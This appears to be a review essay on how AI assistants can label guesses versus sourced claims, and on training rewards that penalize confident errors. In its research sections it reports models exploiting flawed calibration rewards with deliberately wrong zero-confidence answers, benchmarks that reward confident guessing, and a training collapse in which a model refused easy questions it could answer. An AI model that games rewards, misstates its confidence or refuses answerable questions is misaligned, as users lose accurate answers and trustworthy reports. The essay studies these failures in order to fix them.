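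The directive treats the likelihood of an event separately from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the estimate. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, while someone who knows nothing about the coin might give the same estimate with low confidence. To avoid confusion, the directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An assistant could write, "The rule probably took effect in July. I have low confidence in this estimate because I know only the usual delay before a rule takes effect."

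Even with these rules, ODNI tells analysts to give every judgment that would be useful to the reader, and not to avoid difficult ones just to lower the risk of being wrong.

Wikipedia has a stricter rule, under which editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. If one page dates the allergen rule's publication to March and another reports that such rules usually start four months later, an editor could include both facts but couldn't add that the rule took effect in July. Readers therefore don't have to notice or understand a label. But an assistant under the same rule couldn't tell the baker what the regulation means for a bakery unless somebody had already written about bakeries. The analysts' approach suits an assistant better, as long as readers notice the labels and the labels are right.

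### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, they should mention uncertainty whenever it would, or should, affect what the user does. The warning should become more explicit as the doubt and the seriousness of a possible mistake increase. The document lists several causes of uncertainty, including information that is out of date because of the knowledge cutoff.

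OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. A hedged guess is therefore better than no answer only if it is right, and the ranking alone doesn't specify how sure a model should be before it offers one.

The sample phrases mostly express doubt or give its cause. A model with a leading guess might write "I think" or "It might be", and one with old information might write "If my information is up to date". "If my calculations are correct" comes closest to marking an inference. The baker couldn't learn from any of these phrases that the July date came from the usual interval. In one worked example, however, the model answers a difficult mathematics problem with 337 and adds that it relied on an assumption it isn't sure of. OpenAI labels that reply as having "minor issues", even though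 the solution is flawed.

By default, the models should also avoid stating their uncertainty as a percentage. This probably makes conversation more natural, but it leaves users with probability words that have no agreed scale. It also loses some information, since Tao and colleagues found that stated percentages separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as hedges did.

On legal questions, the assistant by default briefly says that it is not a professional or suggests consulting one. Either notice would apply to the whole answer, so a reader couldn't tell from it which date to check.

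According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the document, in August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models with 596 prompts on 225 points from the document. Overall compliance was 72 per cent for GPT-4o, 89 per cent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. With fewer than three prompts per point, the test can't show how reliably a model marks a guess about a recent law. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the answers, including its own, so its top score deserves some caution.

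### The AI Act question, answered twice

Suppose an assistant's training data ends in early 2026. In September 2026, a company asks it when the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, and the assistant has no web search. It might reply:

> The AI Act's high-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but lawmakers did not adopt it in time.

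This answer contains four claims with different kinds of support.

| Claim | What the assistant has to go on | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The original law set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk duties | The law itself and long-standing commentary on it | Documented |
| The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | The proposal and early reports about it | Documented |
| Lawmakers did not adopt the delay in time | Nothing | Guess |
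| The duties have applied since 2 August 2026 | The original date, combined with the guess | Inference |

The company asked about the last of these, and the answer depends entirely on the guess. The two documented claims make the guess seem more believable, but they don't support it.

The assistant could have known that the outcome was open. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, which covers the original proposal, says it was uncertain whether lawmakers would adopt the delay before the August deadline. It adds that if negotiations ran past that date, regulators could technically enforce duties that a later law might excuse. A model trained on reports like this would have a source for both the proposal and the uncertainty about its adoption.

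A marked answer could read:

> The AI Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. My information ends in early 2026, before lawmakers had decided. They probably agreed to some delay, because the technical standards were late, but I am guessing. Any amendment to Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 would appear in the EU's Official Journal, which is worth checking before you rely on the August date.

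The assistant names the law but can't link to it, because it is writing from memory. It includes a judgment, as an intelligence analyst would, and gives its basis. It also tells the company which document would settle the question.

The first answer was wrong. The Digital Omnibus took effect six days before the duties were due to begin. It moved them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in products, as Leaseurope (2026), a leasing trade association, explains, so the company still had well over a year to prepare. Garrigues (2026), a law firm, says the amendment was published "at the very last minute", on 24 July, so the opposite guess was also far from certain.

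If the assistant had written "Lawmakers adopted the delay, so the duties do not apply yet", it would have been right, but with no more evidence than before. The sentence would still have needed to be labelled as a guess, because the label tells the reader what the claim is based on.

According to CADE, the Commission's proposal would have let the Commission bring the start forward if it decided that standards or guidance were ready. Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply. The adopted text sets fixed dates instead. An assistant that assumed lawmakers had passed the proposal unchanged would also have been guessing, though less obviously, and would have been wrong about how the delay worked.

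Applying the dates to the company's own product would also require inferring whether the product counts as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on that question were still a draft when the amendment appeared, according to the law firm Paul Weiss.

### Ways to show the difference

The marked answer puts its labels into the sentences. An assistant could also separate documented claims from guesses by layout, dates, links or color.

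| Format | In the AI Act answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wording in the sentence | "They probably agreed to some delay, but I am guessing" | Makes the answer longer |
| Separate paragraph for inferences | Documented dates first, guesses below | The reader may stop after the first paragraph |
| "As of" date | "As of early 2026, the start date was 2 August 2026" | Leaves open whether anything has changed |
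| Link for each claim | A link to the 2024 law after the original date | A missing link is easy to overlook |
| Visual label | The guess in a different color | Copying the plain text removes it |

Putting the guess in a separate paragraph can mislead readers in this case. The first paragraph would correctly give 2 August 2026 as the date set by the law, and a hurried reader would take that as the answer. If the answer depends on the guess, the guess has to appear next to the date.

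"As of" dates are particularly useful against outdated information. A model hedges when it is uncertain, but one without information about the amendment to section 574b of the German Civil Code may give the old version with full confidence. It can still write "as of 2023" if it has the date of its source.

An example in the *Model Spec* shows how much the date matters. OpenAI rejects an answer that gives Paraguay's population as "currently" 6,109,644 because the figure is probably out of date, even though the answer cites the 2022 census. The preferred answer uses a web search to give a figure as of January 2025. Without web search, the model could have kept the census figure and left out "currently".

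Each claim's label should give the source's date, if it is available, rather than the model's knowledge cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy fell well before its stated cutoff, so an answer from it labelled with the cutoff date could describe a situation that had already changed by that date.

Links work well for documented claims, as long as the cited page supports them. They are much less useful for marking guesses, because the reader has to notice that a link is missing and work out whether the assistant guessed or failed to cite a page it had read.

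Labels in the text are also more likely than visual ones to survive when the company's lawyer pastes the answer into an email or another model shortens it. In Kwon's compression experiment, models kept a doubt more often when it was on its own labelled line than when it was in brackets. A line such as "Basis: guess, no source after early 2026" might therefore survive better than a colored background, though Kwon didn't test policy answers of this kind.

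### How researchers used a labelled answer

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what people do with detailed labels. PaperTrail is an interface that splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims, then matches them. Users can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence from a paper. Teal cards show claims the answer included, red cards show relevant claims it left out, and a bar shows overall coverage.

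Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared PaperTrail with a simpler interface, in which clicking a highlighted sentence showed the original source passage. The 26 participants, who were scientists and engineers at NASA, each used one interface to edit an AI-written synthesis of four papers on Mars exploration and the other to edit an AI-written defence of one of the papers. Each draft was about 300 words long, with a suggested editing time of 20 minutes. About half of the participants used PaperTrail first, so that the order of the interfaces would not determine the result.

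The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft each participant kept:

$$\text{reliance} = 1 - \frac{\text{word edits}}{\text{word count of the longer version}}$$

The reliance calculation left out common words such as "the". If the draft and final version each had 100 remaining words and the participant had replaced 30 of them, reliance would be 0.70.

| Average result | Source passages only | PaperTrail |
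|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and final text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on source features and similar | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail but kept about as much of its text.

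The result is weaker evidence against labels than it appears. The reliance measure counts edits, whether or not they corrected anything. One participant made no changes but asked the model questions to verify its answers, and would have scored as relying on it completely. Someone who checked every claim and found them all correct would get the same score. The study also didn't count the errors participants caught, so it doesn't show whether they were right to trust the model less.

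The conditions discouraged checking as well. New questions took around 90 seconds to answer, and over half the participants mentioned a lack of time. One wrote that the time limit led them to depend on the AI more. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because slow responses had kept them from using the information. With 26 people left, the study could easily have missed a modest change in behavior. Because both interfaces showed sources, the study compared more detail with less and can't show what happens when readers get labels instead of none.

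One result suggested that PaperTrail affected how people worked. With the simpler interface, participants who trusted the model more also kept more of its text, with a correlation of 0.57, but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Martin-Boyle and colleagues speculate that the detailed labels increased trust for some people and reduced it for others.

The earlier lab studies they reviewed had more encouraging results for simple cues. Highlighting a model's confidence helped people catch errors, and verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Persistent disclaimers could work too. Marking uncertainty word by word reduced overreliance, but it often slowed readers down and did not reliably help them judge when to rely on an answer.

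Explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. This is a problem for the marked AI Act answer, which includes the late standards as the reason for its guess. The company can check that reason, but including it may also make the guess more persuasive. Keeping the reason short and putting "I am guessing" right beside it seems sensible, though none of these studies tested that wording.

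### Clutter and incorrect labels

The marked AI Act answer has 73 words, and the unmarked one has 28. A company planning its compliance work can probably accept the extra length, but a 20-claim summary with every claim marked this way would be exhausting to read. One PaperTrail participant called the interface "cluttered" on a small laptop screen, where its windows showed only a line or two at a time.

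Developers also have reasons to cut warnings. In March 2026, OpenAI listed fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements in GPT-5.3 Instant. Cutting a stock warning from a well-documented claim helps the reader, but the AI Act answer would lose its most important information without "I am guessing".

Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest giving simple source links for easy questions and the full breakdown for complex or controversial ones. Users could open more detail when they wanted it. To decide which claims get a visible label, an assistant could use OpenAI's rule of thumb, which is to mention uncertainty that would affect what the user does. In the AI Act answer, the claim about adoption clearly needs a label, but the exact day in November when the Commission made its proposal doesn't, because the company would do the same thing whichever day it was.

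Incorrect labels are harder to deal with. Suppose a summary contains 15 documented claims and five guesses, and the assistant correctly labels 13 of the documented claims and four of the guesses. The "documented" label then covers 14 claims, one of which is a guess, and the "guess" label covers six. A reader can find four of the five guesses by checking only those six claims. But the fifth guess is harder to find than it would be without labels, because the assistant has labelled it "documented".

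Automatic labelling can go wrong in several places, including extraction, because a system can't label a claim that it fails to extract. In offline tests, PaperTrail's method recovered 88 per cent of the claims that people had marked in biomedical abstracts. On a second set of papers, it recovered 62 per cent of the reference claims, but an older language model had written those claims and some may have been poor.

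PaperTrail then flagged evidence in an answer as possibly unsupported if it scored too low on similarity to the evidence from the papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose a lenient threshold after trying five examples, partly so that users would not tire of warnings. Similarity would be a poor test for many policy claims. The baker needs to know the month a rule took effect, but "The rule took effect in July" and "The rule took effect in September" differ by only one word.

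Jing cites a test of long AI-written reports in which adding headings, summaries or "evidence" labels could make a report look better organized without necessarily giving its claims more support.

A claim labelled with a real source can still be wrong if the assistant misreads the source or repeats its confusion. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's notice, gives the amendment's full title, which includes the date 8 July 2026. An assistant could easily cite that title and write "adopted on 8 July 2026", although the Council had adopted the text on 29 June. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, writes that the "entry into force" of the high-risk provisions has moved to 2027 or 2028, but the amendment changed the date from which they apply. An assistant that copied the phrase would repeat the confusion. For the July date, a narrower label such as "The regulation's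 title gives the date 8 July 2026" is safer because it is accurate without guessing what happened that day.

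## Rewards that make guessing costly

OpenAI's written rules rank "I don't know" above a confident wrong answer, but many tests that developers use to compare models give both the same score. Kalai and colleagues liken these tests to a school exam that awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a student who isn't sure should always guess.

Suppose a question on such a test is when the invented allergen rule took effect, and a model with no source for the date has a 45 per cent chance of being right if it answers "July". That answer scores 0.45 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing would still score higher on average with a 5 per cent chance of being right, or any chance above zero. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

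When a benchmark gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that knows the same facts but admits its gaps, and a developer who picks the version with the best score will pick the guesser. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no such credit. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and the model's instructions suggest that "I don't know" could rate below a fair answer with invented details. Base models make errors partly because some facts appear only once in their training data, and this kind of scoring helps explain why post-training doesn't remove those errors.

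### Setting a confidence target

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. The penalty depends on a *confidence target*, the probability of being right that a model must exceed before it should answer. With a target of $p$, a right answer earns 1, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $p/(1-p)$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the average reward for answering is

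$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $p$. At a target of 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6 points on average, so the model does better by abstaining.

| Confidence target | Cost of an error | Average reward for a 60% guess | Better choice |
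|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Some school exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The size of the penalty determines whether a model scores better by answering boldly or cautiously. If the question states the target, a single model can adjust to it and do well under both small and large penalties. A baker about to print 10,000 labels might want a target of 0.9, while someone merely curious might accept 0.5.

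Kalai and colleagues want these penalties added to the mainstream benchmarks. They think a few separate hallucination tests won't change much while models can still score higher by guessing on all the others.

### A test that penalizes errors

One of those separate tests is AA-Omniscience, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. It consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

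*AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that only three leading models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but their hallucination rates were 64 and 81 per cent. GPT-5 therefore gave wrong answers to about 49 of every 100 questions, ten more than it got right. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy.

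Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. The October 2026 update removed questions that had become too easy, so comparisons with 2025 if anything understate the improvement.

Those two figures imply that Fable 5.2 gave wrong answers to about 12 per cent of the questions, and partial answers or none to about 9 per cent. It is the best model on this test and is right far more often than the leaders of 2025, but its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, would still be somewhere over half.

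Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next at 8 per cent. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. Someone choosing an assistant for policy summaries would need to look at both the hallucination rate and the net score.

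### Training with a fixed penalty

Developers can use the same scoring to train a model. In *reinforcement learning*, the part of post-training that uses the model's own attempts, a grader scores each attempt and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence target at 0.5.

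They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions from a benchmark called CRAG. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward of −1 for both errors and abstentions. The table shows the results when the model also received retrieved documents.

| Version of the model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Errors and abstentions both cost 1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
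| TruthRL, only errors cost 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Per 100 questions, TruthRL gave about four fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones than a copy trained with a reward that penalized abstaining as much as being wrong. TruthRL got 74 per cent of the questions it answered right, compared with 60 per cent for the copy.

The difference comes from how training compares responses. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose one response to the question about the July date is wrong and another is "I don't know". If both score −1, neither is above average and the model learns nothing from them. Under TruthRL they score −1 and 0, so training reinforces "I don't know". If the group instead contains abstentions and right answers, the abstentions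 score below average and become less likely.

Rewarding abstention directly was less successful. With a reward of 0.5 for "I don't know", the model abstained on 34 per cent of questions and its wrong answers fell to 16 per cent, but its right answers fell to about 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues also tried giving a full point for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed 256 times in a row, which made TruthRL slightly worse overall. They suggest that the list of these questions went out of date as the model learned.

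### Rewarding an accurate confidence rating

A fixed penalty trains the model for one level of risk. The alternative is to have the model always answer and state its confidence, so that each user can decide how much confidence is enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version of this RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward is

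$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts.

If the chance of being right is $q$, the average reward reaches its maximum of $q^2$ when $c$ equals $q$. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right gets 0.36 on average if it states 60 per cent, but only about 0.24 if it states 95 per cent. Because $q^2$ rises with $q$, the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

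The formula needs its first $y$ because, with the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and lose nothing, while a model that honestly stated 60 per cent confidence would lose 0.24 on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do exploit badly designed rewards this way on some questions in ordinary datasets. They proved that RLCR's reward and those built from confidence targets belong to one family that gives models no incentive to do this.

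The connection is quite direct. Imagine that a model takes the same question under every target from 0 to 1, and answers whenever its stated confidence is above the target. Scale the rewards so that a right answer earns $1-p$ and a wrong one costs $p$. Adding up the rewards over all the targets and doubling the total gives

$$2\int_0^c (1-p)\,dp = 1-(1-c)^2 \quad\text{if right}, \qquad -2\int_0^c p\,dp = -c^2 \quad\text{if wrong}$$

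which is RLCR's reward. So stating a confidence is like committing in advance to an answer or an abstention at every possible penalty.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that required combining two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information to answer. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, produced 63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. RLCR produced 62.1 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. For mathematics, the calibration error was 0.26 with ordinary training and 0.10 with RLCR.

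Discrimination improved less, with an AUROC of 0.69 after RLCR and 0.50 after ordinary training. On six other sets of questions, calibration error after RLCR averaged 0.21, which was much worse than on the questions it was trained for but better than the 0.46 after ordinary training. A model trained with RLCR on trivia could therefore be poorly calibrated on new laws.

### One model for many targets

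Kalai and colleagues' proposal requires a model that adjusts to the target in the question. Wu and colleagues tried to train one by varying the target at random and matching the penalty for errors to it. The model gave wrong answers at almost the same rate whatever the target. They attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once, while other researchers argued that a single model lacks the capacity for every level of risk.

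*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traces the failure to a step in GRPO. After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are.

| Target | Rewards (wrong, abstained) | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
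| 0.9 | −9, 0 | −4.5, +4.5 | −1, +1 |

The penalty is nine times as large at the higher target, but the last column is the same for both targets because the division removes the difference in every group with only two kinds of outcome. The difference remains only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which were rare and became rarer during training.

RLEC, the repair proposed by He and colleagues, leaves out the division. Without it, a few errors at high targets can dominate the training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. They therefore multiply all three rewards by $(1-p)^b$ and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. By the end of training, an error at a target of 0.9 loses 0.9 points instead of 9, and a right answer earns 0.1. Because all the rewards for a target are scaled equally, this doesn't change when answering has a higher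 expected reward than abstaining. Keeping $b$ at 1 from the start made the model nearly insensitive to the target again, and keeping it at 0 made its abstention rate swing sharply.

With RLEC, a single model with four billion parameters abstained more often as the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9. Its abstention rate rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, averaged over eight benchmarks, and its accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, still below the 90 per cent requested. The table shows results on five of the benchmarks for a model with 30 billion parameters that He and colleagues also trained. The shortfall is how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, with zero for any target that the model met.

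| Benchmark | Accuracy when told to answer everything | Average shortfall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95% | 0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 27% | 0 |
| HotpotQA (questions with documents) | 67% | 0.9 |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist facts) | 20% | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8% | 36.8 |

The model met every target on AIME even though it could solve only about a quarter of the problems, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. A failed calculation may leave signs of the error, such as steps that don't fit together, but a wrongly remembered date usually doesn't.

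If the model had answered SimpleQA questions with 8 per cent accuracy at every target, its average shortfall would have been about 37.5 points, almost the same as the actual figure. Its overall score shows that it abstained on many of these questions, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. A question about when a minor agency rule starts is much closer to a SimpleQA question than to an AIME problem.

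RLEC came closer than RLCR to the requested accuracy at both model sizes. On a score that also gives credit for answering, RLCR did better with the small model and RLEC with the large one. RLEC also offers finer control, since it responded to targets one percentage point apart, while RLCR's confidence ratings came only in steps of ten points.

### When a model stops answering altogether

Penalties can also make a model decline questions it could answer correctly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, with penalties that made answering everything a losing strategy. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 easy questions that were not in the training set fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it still got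 94 to 97 per cent right.

Penalties on the hard questions also suppressed answers to the easy ones, because training changes a general tendency to answer that affects every question. A perfectly rational test-taker would have skipped only the hard questions. When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

The model then had trouble recovering. If $a$ is its probability of answering, the effect of the reward on that tendency is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when $a$ is 0.5 but only about 0.008 when $a$ is 0.008. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back towards its original behavior, but here that pull shrinks by the same factor. The average reward also rises towards zero, because the model loses no points when it doesn't answer, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady improvement.

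A seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but Che and colleagues ran that experiment only once. They made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first word, so the collapse might look different in a model that can refuse in any wording.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of collapse in a maze game, Minesweeper and mathematics. The reward is 1 for success, $p$ for stopping safely and 0 for an error, so an attempt is again worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds $p$. In the maze, the program trained with standard methods gave up every time once $p$ reached 0.3.

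Their solution, GracefulRL, maximizes a different quantity:

$$(1-p)\log P(\text{right}) + p\log\bigl(1-P(\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

As the chance of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so training keeps pushing the model back towards answering. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting of a four-billion-parameter model reduced wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and right answers by only about three percentage points. But the formula can also favour answering when the original rewards would not. When $p$ is 0.75, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right does best to answer about 62 per cent of the time under this formula, but never under the original rewards.

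Che and colleagues prefer to remove abstention from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, as in RLCR, but training puts extra weight on correctness. Developers apply a confidence threshold only when the model is in use. In their small model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent. The confidence came from a separate readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could state its confidence in words.

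TruthRL, which also penalizes errors, did not collapse. Che and colleagues point to its small penalty and suggest that answering its training questions with the help of retrieval was probably worthwhile on average. That fits the results for Llama, which was right more often than wrong before training when given documents. It fits less well with the results for a Qwen model tested without documents, which got 31 per cent right and 48 per cent wrong before training and still answered about a third of the questions afterwards. Losing points by answering everything may be necessary for a collapse but not sufficient.

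### Adjusting the reward for each question

TruthRL gives every abstention the same reward, whether or not the model could have answered. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this reward depend on the model's other responses to the same question. Abstaining earns a positive reward if most of the model's attempted answers were wrong, and is penalized if most were right.

The method estimates the probability that the model's accuracy on the question is below 50 per cent. Before any attempts, it treats every accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After three wrong answers and no right ones, the probability is about 94 per cent, and each abstention in the group receives a reward of 0.44. After three right answers and no wrong ones, the probability is about 6 per cent, and each abstention receives −0.44. After one right and one wrong answer, the reward for abstaining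 is zero. A second change increases the penalty for a wrong answer as the model's confidence rises, from about 1.05 at 30 per cent confidence to 1.41 at 90 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues compared CalibraRL with TruthRL on three sets of questions, giving both the same Wikipedia passages. The counts below are calculated from their published averages.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
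|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42 | 20 | 37 |
| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36 | 14 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 38 | 23 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL | 40 | 19 | 41 |

For Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. For Llama, it gave about six fewer right answers and six fewer wrong ones, so accuracy on answered questions rose from 65 to 69 per cent, but the model abstained much more often. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. CalibraRL also lowered calibration error by an average of 31 per cent compared with the models before training, not with TruthRL.

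If the model abstains in every response in a group, all the responses earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. CalibraRL therefore has no obvious way to get a model that has stopped answering to start again.

### Whole answers with a known answer key

All these methods need questions whose answers the grader already knows. Nobody has an answer key for a law passed last week, and an old key can reward outdated answers. For example, a question written in 2024 about section 574b of the German Civil Code would reward a model for giving the old handwriting rule and penalize it for giving the current one.

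The methods also give one grade to each response. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating a longer text as wrong if it contains any falsehood, though they add that counting degrees of error would be more natural. If a summary has 20 claims, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only 36 per cent. Even at a target of 0.5, the model would do best to withhold the entire summary. A reader would much rather have 19 good claims and a warning about the other one, so each claim should be graded separately. Zhang and colleagues leave longer answers to future work.

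These rewards also lack a separate category for hedges. "It probably took effect in July" must count as right, wrong or an abstention, although it is more useful than "I don't know" and safer than a plain statement. RLCR comes closest to handling hedges, since a confidence of 60 per cent is a kind of hedge, but it assigns a single number to the whole answer.

Finally, the rewards depend on whether an answer is right, and an answer can be right without a source. If rules of this kind took effect on the usual schedule 80 per cent of the time, a model with a target of 0.75 would earn the most reward by stating the July date as fact. A penalty for errors would make such guesses wrong less often, but the baker still couldn't tell that July was a guess.

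## Training on recent events, claim by claim

If training gives one grade to a whole summary, the grade affects every sentence in it. Suppose a model summarizes the invented allergen rule, taking the March publication date from a source and guessing that the rule starts in July. If the guess is right, training reinforces the whole summary, including the unhedged wording of the guess. If the guess is wrong, training makes the March sentence less likely too. Over many attempts some of these effects cancel out, but the model still gets no signal about which sentence needed a warning.

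### A confidence for every claim

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method in which the model reasons about the question, then lists the claims it could make, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. For the allergen rule, it might give the March date 0.95 and the July date 0.4. Liu and Wang trained Llama 3.1 8B to do this in three stages.

1. The model learns the format from sample answers. A checking program searches the web for evidence on each claim, and a larger model resets the confidence to above 0.8 if the evidence supports the claim, about 0.5 if it is inconclusive and near 0 if there is no support. A round of reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with the model's reasoning.
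2. The model learns to give better confidence ratings. It sees pairs of answers that make the same claims with different ratings, and training makes the corrected version more likely.
3. The model learns to make more accurate claims. Training in this stage skips the words and numbers that express confidence, so it doesn't directly alter what the model learned in the second stage.

The reward in the third stage is

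$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k - 0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if the evidence supports claim $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. A supported claim earns 0.4 points and an unsupported one loses 0.6, so a claim is worth making only if its chance of support is above 60 per cent. This is a confidence target of 0.6, applied to each claim instead of the whole answer. A summary with 15 supported claims and five unsupported ones earns 3 points, and removing the five raises that to 6.

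When the model is in use, a program removes claims below a chosen confidence level. The final answer shows the confidence beside each remaining claim. The table compares CURE with an earlier method that rewards accuracy, detail and relevance. It also compares how well CURE and the original model tell their right claims from their wrong ones.

| Test | Supported claims, earlier method | Supported claims, CURE | AUROC, original model | AUROC, CURE |
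|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The gains in accuracy are more impressive than the confidence ratings. An AUROC of 0.67 is below the 0.71 at which Yona and colleagues' simulated model had to withhold half its correct answers. On biographies, CURE's ratings identified errors no better than the original model's word probabilities.

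Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together, as RLCR does for single answers. About 95 per cent of the confidence ratings ended up above 0.9. As the claims improved, high confidence became safe for nearly all of them. The reward also varied mostly with which claims an answer contained, so it gave little information about whether the ratings were right.

Like the rewards for whole answers, CURE's reward doesn't depend on whether the model had a source. If the checking program finds a page confirming the July date, the lucky guess counts as a supported claim.

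### Hedges that match the model's confidence

Checking claims requires evidence, which may be scarce for a new law. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoid this by using only the model's own answers. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. Take one answer from the model.
2. Split it into claims.
3. Measure the confidence in each claim from the model's other answers to the same question, much as *MetaFaith* does.
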